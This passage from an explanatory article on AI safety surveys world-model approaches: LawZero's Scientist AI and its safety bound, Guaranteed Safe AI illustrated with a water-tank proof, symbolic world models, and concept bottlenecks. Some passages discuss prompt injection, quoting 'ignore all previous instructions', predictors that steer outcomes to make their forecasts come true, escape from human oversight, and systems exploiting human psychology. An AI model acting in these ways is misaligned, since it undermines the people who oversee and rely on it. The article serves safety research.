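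This argument is reasonable in the case of drugs, where opinions and measurements often differ and the data show which was right. It gives less reason for confidence on topics where opinions and measurements never differ. Bengio and colleagues present it as support for two assumptions that they want people to test. The first is that variables about the world will play a central role in the best explanations of the data, and the second is that the Predictor will interpret statements as people intend them. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that the approach gives enough assurance for safety without fully solving the problem of eliciting a system's hidden knowledge.

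The paper also includes a proposition that the Predictor will rarely be overconfident. A failure occurs when, for example, the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 while the posterior gives it less than 0.90. Under the proposition, the share of such failures among users' questions shrinks to zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions, and the result then follows in a few lines. Whether a real training procedure would converge is an engineering question, and the paper leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work.

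### Keeping the effects of answers out of training

A predictor can be accurate by making its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then throws it. Rewarding a network for forecasts that come true after they are released could teach it to do something similar.

Consequence-invariance requires that no training signal depend on the effects of the system's outputs. This rules out rewarding the Predictor for answers that users like, or releasing several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. The Predictor may still learn to predict the effects of its answers, including harmful effects. Training can correct those predictions when they are wrong, but it cannot reward the Predictor for causing the effects.

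Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. If the system announces a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers stay calm and 5% is about right. If it announces 90%, customers rush to withdraw their money and 90% is about right. A forecast that ignored its own influence would be less accurate, so Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor estimate the outcome separately for each possible announcement. An announcement q is consistent if q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)), where "do" means that somebody sets the announcement to q and the Predictor estimates what follows. Both 5% and 90% are consistent in the bank example, so the Scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor whose rules people can read and audit, has to choose between them. It might choose the less harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such counterfactual questions as an open problem.

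The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle σ swaps possible futures while leaving the past and every prior probability unchanged. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such shuffle, so the Predictor gets the same score when the futures are swapped. Training towards the posterior fits this definition well because the posterior does not change under these shuffles.

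Bengio and colleagues describe a toy case in which a number moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast when the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by making a step to the right likely whenever the number is below 10 and a step to the left likely whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because its forecasts have to stay the same when left and right are swapped. If it makes a step to the right likely at −5, it has to make a step to the left equally likely at +5.

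It can still steer the number to 0, because that rule is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap and adds that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which it does not analyse. This could matter a great deal in practice, because it is hard to say what the equally probable mirror image of a power cut or an epidemic would be.

Records of events after a Predictor's release may enter the dataset for a later training run. The training signal stays clean within each run, but the later Predictor learns from a world that the earlier one has influenced. The design also forbids using deployment outcomes to select future Predictors. A company that dropped the versions its customers disliked would break this rule, even if its training code met every requirement.

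### Withholding an answer

An accurate answer can itself be dangerous. In an example from LawZero, a user asks how likely a certain procedure is to produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates 55%. Before releasing this number, the Scaffold checks how likely a designated harm would be with and without the release. In the example, the risk after release is 30%. If the risk without release were 1%, the Scaffold would withhold the 55% and return the symbol "noprediction".

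This check, the guardrail, measures risk in log-odds, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. An increase in probability from 1% to 30% raises the log-odds by about 3.7. An increase from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds about as much as an increase from 10% to 18%, so the guardrail can respond to small absolute changes in the risk of a rare catastrophe.

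Answers that are each acceptable can together create an unacceptable risk. If α is 0.1, a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 would all pass. If their effects added, they would raise the log-odds by 10, multiplying the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. They have to assume that even a guardrail with a perfect posterior would stay within this limit, and they suggest that developers could divide an overall risk budget among the answers.

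The same Predictor answers the question and estimates the harm, so if it has learned nothing about some toxin, it may miss the danger that would justify withholding an answer. LawZero expects familiar tricks against language models to be much less effective, because the Scientist AI would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words. That is plausible for instructions hidden in documents, but the safety argument does not cover adversarial queries. An attacker could also try to fool the process that decides which records are facts.

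Another objection is that a useful system has to act by running experiments, searching databases and using tools, and that competitors that do so would overtake one that does not. Bengio and colleagues again reply that these abilities belong in the Scaffold, where people can inspect the goals, and that the Predictor can estimate the risks. They acknowledge that the complete system may then be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

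### The safety bound

Even with these rules, training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability of this.

The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight. For a Predictor Q, let a_H(Q) be the rise in the log-odds of H when the system releases Q's answers through the guardrail over the whole deployment, compared with releasing nothing. Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) is greater than A_safe. This definition depends on the amount of harm, not on intent.

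Next, consider all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce before any training. Sort them into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may raise the dangerous fraction within a band, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so. At every step of training, then,

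probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove this, note that the dangerous fraction within any band is at most R_shell at the start, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so after training it is at most C_bad × R_shell. Because this bound holds in every band, it also holds for the average over the bands, however training distributes the Predictors among them.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. With the same R_shell and a C_bad of a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem only requires C_bad to be finite, so the result is useful in practice only with separate arguments that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

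The paper argues in its discussion of R_shell that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe psychological harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. The paper supposes that H occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each user as safe. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

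Without independence the figure could be completely different. A network that has not learned that flattery can feed a delusion may misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one Predictor in a hundred had this gap, the dangerous fraction could be close to one in a hundred. An appendix to the paper acknowledges a related problem. It bounds the dangerous fraction within a loss band by

exp(K_B + K_B^μ + log N_H − d_B Ψ_B).

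d_B is roughly the number of separate ways Predictors with the same loss can differ, which is enormous. Ψ_B measures how quickly harmful patterns become rare as that number grows. The other terms account for accidental help from training, bias in the random initialisation and the number of different patterns that would cause the harm. If Ψ_B is not too small, the last term outweighs the rest and dangerous Predictors are exceedingly rare. But the appendix assumes the rarity that Ψ_B describes, and Bengio and colleagues note that this rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where networks vary a lot with little increase in loss. A single misconception that causes thousands of errors might be an example.

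The argument about C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. Because no training signal refers to the effects of the Predictor's answers, training does not directly favour Predictors that cause harm, and any concentration on them would be accidental. An accidental concentration is harder to rule out, because C_bad compares trained networks with random networks that have the same loss. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody can collect the ones needed for the comparison in the bands that matter. The paper suggests other probes, including adversarial searches for dangerous Predictors within a band and tests of whether the quantities that guide training can identify them. Such searches could refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a failed search would not confirm it.

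Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior would be with the same guardrail. This result applies only to the end point of training, not to the imperfect Predictors that people could build in practice.

Both results measure harm by the posterior's estimates. Suppose a drug causes liver failure after ten years, and nothing in the dataset indicates this. The honest posterior gives the danger a low probability, the guardrail allows the recommendation, and the Predictor counts as safe under the theorem. More computation would not help, because it only brings the Predictor closer to the same mistaken posterior. The safety argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, datasets rigged to steer the posterior, or interactions between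 several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

### Experiments and outside criticism

The full design had not been tested when the paper appeared in July 2026, and could not be until the contextualization algorithm was finished. Fornasiere and colleagues write that work on the components is under way, with tests at increasing scales, but give no results. LawZero's research page includes an experiment showing that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can often detect when researchers mask or add noise to their internal activity. That result has no direct bearing on whether contextualized data makes a model more truthful.

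*JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a related idea: training a language model on data enriched with "world context", structured information about the real-world setting of a text. The developers add this context because raw text often leaves unclear when and where something happened, and models often can't fill in those details from background knowledge as readers can. However, they do not divide the data into facts and claims, and they use it in every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, which LawZero wants to avoid when training its Predictor. Even a large improvement in their model would therefore be weak evidence for the Scientist AI.

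Some of the assumptions would be fairly easy to test. Bengio and colleagues propose using pairs of queries that differ only in form. In the drug example, researchers could add a press release to the Predictor's evidence and ask for the probabilities of "the maker said that the drug works" and "the drug works". The first should jump to nearly 1, while the second should rise only modestly, as in the calculation above, where it went from 0.50 to 0.60. If the second jumped too, the network would be treating the factual form as another way of reporting claims. Repeating the test with paraphrases and translations would show whether the difference depends on particular wording.

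Researchers could run such a test on an existing language model after training it further on contextualized data. LawZero plans to start its own Predictor from a randomly initialized network, since an existing model has already learned to imitate people, but Bengio and colleagues think experiments with existing models could still provide evidence about the approach. Success would at least show that a network can learn the difference between the form used for verified facts and the form used for claims.

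It is also unknown whether the Predictor would be as capable as an ordinary language model. The paper argues that contextualization adds information without removing any. In principle, a language model's next-word predictions could be computed from the Predictor by adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with each word. The paper does not show that current training methods can make a Predictor that capable.

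Some outside critics doubt that the approach is technically solid in practice, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026. The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which predates the safety bound, argues that the method falls short in both theory and practice, and that the proposal "fails to think through the consequences of success". Its author expects the Scientist AI to have the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

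Even an accurate Predictor is a worry because someone with access to it could use it to build an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, and carry it out. The theorem would still hold for the Predictor, but the program would be an agent with whatever goal its author chose. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system and bar the public from asking it how agents would behave. These restrictions would make such a program harder for outsiders to run but would not stop the people who control the Predictor.

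## Writing the world model as an explicit, checkable model

LawZero's Predictor would answer questions in ordinary language, but the network producing the answers would be as hard to interpret as any other. Other researchers want a world model that people can inspect and check, such as a set of equations or a computer program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches. Bengio is a co-author, and the paper includes an early version of his proposal in this family.

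### A model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier looks for a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, and this proof is a certificate that others can check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of code can do it. People have to trust that code, the world model and the specification, but they don't need to understand how the AI system works.

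A world model lets engineers prove statements about outcomes, such as "the tank never overflows". Without one, they can only prove statements about inputs and outputs, such as "the controller never starts the pump while the gauge reads 80 or more". The certificate can show that an accident is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability. Either way, the model should include every effect of the system that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be precise, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes rather than underestimate it.

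An alternative is to make the AI system itself readable and prove things about it directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this is often harder than writing a readable world model. In their example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well, so a readable model of the game is easier to write than a readable program that plays well. They add that which approach is harder may vary by domain.

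### A water tank, from model to certificate

Suppose a neural network decides every minute whether to run the pump that fills a town's water tank. It saves electricity by anticipating demand, and nobody understands how. The specification is that the water level must stay between 10 and 90 cm. An engineer writes the world model by hand, with these invented numbers:

- The pump raises the level by 4 to 6 cm a minute when it is on.
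- Customers lower the level by 0 to 3 cm a minute.
- The gauge is wrong by at most 2 cm.

In symbols, the level h becomes h + p − d after a minute, where p is the amount the pump adds and d is the amount customers take. The engineer also puts a rule between the network and the pump. The rule keeps the pump off when the gauge reads 80 or more and on when it reads 20 or less. At other readings, the network controls the pump.

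The model gives no probabilities for demand, so the proof has to hold even if the whole town turns on its taps at the worst moment. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment, called nondeterminism, for human behaviour in general, so that engineers don't have to predict what people will do.

The verifier has to show that if the level is between 10 and 90 cm now, it will still be in that range a minute later. There are four cases.

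| | Pump on | Pump off |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level a minute later | The gauge read below 80, so the level was below 82 and is now below 88 | The level cannot rise, so it is at most 90 |
| Lowest level a minute later | The level rises by at least 4 − 3 = 1, so it is at least 11 | The gauge read above 20, so the level was above 18 and is now above 15 |

All four results are within the limits, so a tank that starts within the limits will be within them at the end of every minute. These four cases are the certificate, and they hold whatever the network outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, from no guarantee, through ad hoc testing, to a proof that people can read and check themselves. The proof for the tank reaches level 10. For a realistic system, the proof might run to millions of steps, and people would rely on the program that checks it instead of reading it themselves.

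Now suppose the gauge sticks at 50 cm. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. If the network keeps the pump on and nobody is using water, the level can rise from 50 cm to above 90 cm in seven minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and having a backup system ready to take over. Here the model provides a test. If a working gauge reads 50, the level is at least 48 cm. Five minutes of pumping must raise it to at least 53, and the gauge should then read at least 51. If it still reads 50, something is wrong, and the backup can stop the pump before the level passes 82. But the test fails if the network runs the pump every other minute. A steady reading of 50 would then fit the model, because customers might be using water as fast as it comes in. If they are actually using none, the tank could exceed its limit within a quarter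 of an hour without any alarm.

The paper gives a formula for this kind of risk. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each step, a system with a valid proof will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, the tank has at least a 99.86% chance of staying within its limits for a day, but the formula guarantees only 59% for a year. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, ε would have to be about two in a billion.

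No proof about the tank can establish that figure. If engineers relied only on a record of trouble-free operation, they would need about 3,000 years to be 95% confident, or one year from each of 3,000 identical tanks. They could do better by studying how gauges fail, or by fitting a second gauge that fails independently. The proof still makes their job easier, because they know far more about gauges and pumps than about how an unreadable network will behave in a new situation.

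### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to build the world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column applies their levels to the tank.

| Level | World model | What people can check | Question about the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and design | The system's behaviour in tests | Did it overflow during trials? |
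| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Predictions against observations | Did the simulator predict the gauge readings? |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models and gives them probabilities | Whether it gives enough probability to particular models that people have made | Does it favour the engineer's equation? |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have fully audited | Every variable, causal link and number | Could customers use more than 3 cm a minute? |
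| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | The proof, and the measurements it starts from | Does the model allow for every way the water can move? |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof about the system alone | Can the controller start the pump at a reading of 80? |

A Level 1 simulator can predict well and still be a poor basis for a safety argument. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision. Engineers need to know the causal effect of worse visibility on their own vehicle. If human drivers slow down in fog, the accident records reflect both the fog and the slower driving. A simulator fitted to those records could badly underestimate the danger to a vehicle that keeps its speed.

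Causal models, which start at Level 2, represent what happens when somebody intervenes. Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's approach at this level, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks. The Level 2 test compares the learned model with scientists' existing theories. A system could pass by giving the engineer's equation a probability of 60% and spreading the remaining 40% over thousands of models that nobody has examined. Experts would have to examine those models at Level 3.

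Level 4 replaces the experts' judgement with a proof that the coarse model is a sound abstraction of the detailed one. For every exact arrangement of the water, the level after a minute under the laws of physics, rounded to the centimetre, must be among those the coarse model allows from the rounded starting level. The coarse model may allow things that never happen, but it must not exclude anything that can. This requirement applies only in one direction, whereas De Blanc's translations between two models of a corridor had to agree approximately in both.

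Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone would not be enough to answer most safety questions. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells contain, which no one can deduce from physical laws. Proofs at Level 4 also require a huge amount of computation. They suggest building these proofs in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

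Level 5 gives the most certainty, but only about the narrowest claims. The controller's rule about a reading of 80 holds in every world, even one where the gauge is stuck and the town has flooded. Engineers can mix levels within one system, using a very strict model of the sensors and a looser model of the people.

Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. The engineer's model of the tank is based on experience with pumps and pipes rather than derived from the laws of physics, so it fits their description of Level 3 better. Much of the engineering that people already trust is probably at Level 3 too.

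### Programs written by language models

Writing models by hand is slow, as the history of Cyc shows, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that it could produce an accurate model of an economy or an ecosystem. One of their suggestions is to have language models write the world model as a program. Since language models learn to program from human-written code, the result may be readable by default. Dalrymple and colleagues rate the method at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program, and expect accuracy to be the main difficulty.

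For example, a language model could read a month of records from the water tank and write a short program that predicts the next reading. If the month was dry, the program might fit the records perfectly but leave out rain. An engineer who read the program would probably notice the omission. If the model were a neural network instead, the engineer wouldn't find the omission until it rained and the predictions were wrong.

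In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier research on world models as programs used simple, deterministic environments with plenty of data and human guidance. They set a harder task, in which an agent has only one life to explore a complex, dangerous and partly random environment without guidance, and must work out the environment's rules and write them as an executable program.

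Each of these changes removes something the earlier methods could rely on. In a deterministic environment, one wrong prediction refutes a rule. A single exception doesn't refute a rule that gives an event a 90% chance, and the program's author needs many observations to tell 90% from 70%. An agent with one life cannot collect many observations of the events that would kill it, but a safety proof would depend on the rules for those events.

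The environments in these experiments are software, so researchers can compare the inferred program with the true one. When a program describes a hospital or a power grid, they have no true program to compare it with, so they can only test it against further observations, as they would any scientific theory.

Engineers could also extract a program from a trained network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated method produced Python code for the network's algorithm, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that this code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. Tegmark calls it a toy example. The proof covers only the code, so anyone relying on the original network would also have to show that it agrees with the code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running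 the verified code in place of the network, which makes that step unnecessary.

This small result matters for a recent argument that only symbolic models are adequate. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes a program that multiplies by looking up products in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are right. We trust a pocket calculator because a short theory of how it works implies that it will be right for every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table, because any theory of it would be a list of billions of connection weights.

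Worden adds that conversation depends on common ground, the part of the speakers' world models that they share. It covers physical objects, social life and one another's thoughts. An AI system that talks with people therefore needs an explicit and stable model of that common ground. Worden concludes that this model must consist of symbolic AI or ordinary software if people are to prove anything about it.

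Worden considers a tractable theory of a neural network literally impossible. The adding network is a small counterexample, because a few lines of Python described what its weights computed. It is much less clear whether any short program could describe a network that holds conversations. Even if such programs exist, Worden could be right in practice if nobody can find them.

### A standalone symbolic world-model

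A model of a tank or a vehicle serves one purpose. In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025), the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis wants a single symbolic model with enough knowledge to answer questions people have not been able to answer, such as how to enhance human intelligence or how to make advanced AI safe. People would consult the model, and no AI agent would be attached to it. Ruthenis also requires the model to have three other properties.

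The model must be safe, meaning that neither it nor the process that creates it may turn into an agent with its own goals. It must be easy to interpret. Ruthenis accepts that reading it could take as much work as understanding a vast codebase and learning new physics from a textbook, but readers should not have to solve deep philosophical problems. It must also be well structured, with a hierarchy that lets readers move quickly from general topics to the details they want.

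The proposed method is compression. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 descriptions of water tanks, and a rule for how tanks fill takes 500 characters to write down but saves 200 characters in each description. By the third description, the rule has saved more characters than it takes up, and over the whole dataset it saves almost two million. A program that looks for the shortest possible encoding of the data would therefore discover the rule. Ruthenis expects the shortest encoding of a large and varied dataset to consist of such rules, arranged in a hierarchy, with no information stored twice.

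The encoding also has to be readable, so Ruthenis would measure its length in a language that people know, such as Python. The compressor has to define any concept that Python lacks, and each definition adds to the length. A neural network with a million parameters, at five characters each, would add five million characters, more than it could save on the tanks. The compressor would favor a chain of short definitions, each building on the last, which a patient reader could follow from ordinary Python to concepts that nobody has had before.

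Whether the compressor would include the network depends on the data. If some regularity has no short description, perhaps how faces look or what makes sentences sound natural, including the network might shorten the total description even though it takes five million characters. Ruthenis bets that the world's regularities do have short descriptions, and offers as evidence that people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, each simple enough to hold in mind.

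Ruthenis also argues that readability should add only a fixed amount of computation, because an interpreter of fixed size can always translate a program from one general-purpose language into another. This argument is weaker, because running a neural network in Python makes it no easier to understand. Only the preference for short definitions could make it more readable.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is to find the higher-level object that a set of low-level variables makes up, as when molecules make up a cell. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise a known object in different variables. When you turn your head, the cells in your eye that were responding to a cup start responding to a wall, so no fixed formula can map eye cells to objects. The third is to cut raw data into samples that show the same structure repeatedly.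 The problems are circular because learning objects requires suitable samples, and finding suitable samples requires some knowledge of the objects. Ruthenis admits in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* to having done little work on the third problem.

Several commenters doubted the plan. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the reference world-model, argued that a good world model needs an agent to choose what to learn, because one could study the wrinkles in shirts forever and only something with goals has a reason to study one question over another. Ruthenis replied that people could supply the goals by choosing the dataset and by combining the model's concepts to answer their own questions.

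A researcher in program induction (inferring programs from data) said that the plan needs either a revolution in that field or a complete solution to its central problem. He said his colleagues had used neural methods and hierarchical representations for years, and he could not see what Ruthenis would add. Ruthenis answered that a hard problem can become easy when somebody brings tools from another field, but he declined to explain the advantage publicly, so readers have little basis for judging it.

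Other commenters questioned whether people can read even their own world models. Scientists rely on a sense of which ideas are promising, and few can explain it. Ruthenis thinks the concepts people can name and reason with, which include all of published science, are enough to show that a powerful symbolic model is possible. That is a fair point about published science, but science progresses partly through unwritten judgements, and a model without them might be much less useful than a network that has them.

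The safety requirement also drew the objection that an accurate model of the world has to model the people and machines in it, and that a detailed enough model of a scheming agent might itself scheme. Ruthenis takes this seriously and suggests leaving agents out of the data, for instance by modelling only physics and biology. Another reader warned that a better method for learning world models could be used directly to build a more capable AI agent. Ruthenis agreed and intends to share the sensitive parts only with people who understand the danger.

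### Whether the models can be accurate enough

The stuck gauge is an example of the main objection to this approach. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear from AI happen to bodies and societies, for which nobody has a complete set of rules.

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not make its landing software fail. The proof did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out hardware faults, such as a faulty transistor in the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

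Biology is harder to model than a landing. One application that Dalrymple and colleagues list is a system that screens DNA sequences and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that doing this for a new virus would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate measurements to start from. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped one-millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

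Defenders reply that Dickson is attacking a stronger claim than the paper makes. Martinez Suñe points out that a safety specification can contain probabilities, so a guarantee does not have to mean a failure rate of zero. This is right about the paper, but it does not solve the biological problem. To calculate an upper limit on the probability that a DNA sequence causes harm, you need a model of how sequences cause harm, and if the model omits how a particular virus makes people ill, the calculated limit will be too low.

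A better reply, from a critical comment on Dickson's essay, is that engineers can prove narrower things. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a list requires no model of the human body, because the proof concerns only the machine and strings of letters. Such a machine would be worth having, although a new virus would not be on the list. But the broader ambition Dickson describes does appear in the paper, whose screening example covers any sequence that could help to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical.

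The paper anticipates the objection that the world is too complex to model. It answers that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people challenge them. It also argues that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate models can describe a world where such plans work.

This second argument shows less than the framework needs. The accurate model might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. Planning is also easier than proving safety, because an AI system with a harmful goal only has to find one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof has to cover everything that might follow from the system's output.

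People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they would use nondeterminism. Nondeterminism worked for the tank because the width of the pipes limits how much water customers can take, however much they want. Nothing comparable limits what people might do after reading a chatbot's message. If the model allows every possible reaction, no message is provably safe. Ruling out some reactions requires the knowledge of psychology that engineers hoped to do without.

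*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the framework and proposes using it for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A critic in the comments asked how anyone would write a model of psychology that covers every possible reaction and still allows a useful proof. Restricting such systems to tasks with no human audience would avoid the question, but it would rule out most of what people use chatbots for.

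Dickson's last objection would apply even if the model were perfect. Somebody who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer has to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. Dickson expects this to require continual physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building systems from simple, verified components, including sensors and processors designed to reveal tampering. Inspectors might then have less to examine, but somebody would still have to check that the factory built the components as designed.

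Critics and defenders come closest to agreeing about software, where a model can match the real thing almost exactly. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified programs, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Defenders add that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind rather than having to verify existing ones. Even so, the proofs mostly cover what a program does, and much less its effects elsewhere. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but proving that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of that database, including the bug.

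## Training or finding human concepts inside neural networks

Neural networks recognise faces and continue conversations using regularities that nobody has managed to write down as equations or code. Some researchers therefore want to leave the world model inside the network and tie its internal activity to concepts people already have. They can penalise the network during training when it fails to represent certain concepts, or train it as usual and look for the concepts afterwards.

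A label on one part of a network is of little use if another, unlabelled part produces the answers. The usefulness of each method therefore depends on how much of the network's behaviour the named concepts account for, as well as whether the names are right.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model answers a question in two stages. The first stage takes an input, such as a knee X-ray, and predicts concepts that people have chosen and named, such as whether there are bone spurs. The second stage uses only those predictions to predict the answer, such as the severity of arthritis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) found that these models make about as many errors on the final task as networks that predict the answer directly from the input.

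In an invented example, a model calculates severity from two concepts as 1.2 × spurs + 1.8 × narrowing, where "narrowing" means that the gap in the joint has become smaller. For one X-ray, the first stage gives spurs a probability of 0.9 and narrowing a probability of 0.2, so the severity is 1.08 + 0.36 = 1.44. A doctor who sees that the joint is narrowed can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the severity to 2.88 without retraining the model.

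The second stage receives only the named concepts, so they fully account for what it does. They don't explain how the first stage, an ordinary neural network, decides what counts as a bone spur. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of the input the concept predictions depended on. The concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input, such as the bird's wing for a prediction of wing colour.

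A concept's output can also carry information that its name leaves out, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose swelling also makes arthritis more severe but is not on the list of concepts. If developers train both stages together, the first stage learns both to predict the concepts and to help the second stage predict severity. For a knee with spurs, it could learn to output 0.6 for spurs if the knee is not swollen and 0.9 if it is. Both numbers are above 0.5, so the model still detects the spurs, and the difference adds 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 to the predicted severity for swollen knees. A doctor would read 0.9 as greater confidence that there are spurs, when the higher number means that the knee is swollen.

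Training the stages separately makes leakage much less likely. If the second stage learns from correct labels, which are always 0 or 1, it can't learn a code hidden in the decimals. But it also can't adapt to the mistakes the first stage tends to make, and the model loses whatever information the list omits. Joint training lets the model refine its concepts to improve its predictions, which Koh and colleagues see as an advantage, but this also allows leakage.

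Labeling is another difficulty, since somebody has to mark every concept in every training image. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a way to avoid this manual work, in which the language model GPT-3 lists the concepts for each class of image and a second model, trained on pictures and text, links them to image features. According to *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), these automatic versions still predict less accurately than standard image models, and their labels may not capture what is in a particular image.

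### Training vision models on human comparisons

People can also convey how they organise the world without naming any concepts. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as texture and background colour.

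Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a study published in *Nature*, used such judgements to train vision models. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and multiplying two lists together number by number and adding up the results gives a similarity score S. The model's probability of treating pictures a and b as the closest pair out of a, b and c is

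exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

Suppose a model gives the fox and the starfish a similarity of 2, the fox and the cat 1, and the cat and the starfish 0. It then picks the cat as the odd one out with a probability of 0.67. If training raises the similarity of the fox and the cat to 3, the model picks the starfish with a probability of 0.71.

The researchers started with an existing dataset of 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. It covers only 1,854 pictures, and powerful vision models trained directly on so few quickly overfit and lose much of what they had learned. So the researchers kept a large vision model unchanged and trained only a simple transformation of its output to match the human judgements. The resulting "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of new cases. Guessing would score 33%, and the best possible score was about 67% because people often disagree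 with each other.

The researchers then had the teacher judge ten million new sets of three pictures, drawn from a collection of more than a million, and used its judgements to retrain other vision models. They trained these models to match the teacher's probabilities instead of just its choices, so the models would also learn which cases people find difficult.

To test the results, the researchers collected new human judgements at three levels of abstraction, from broad differences between categories to fine differences within a single category. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority.

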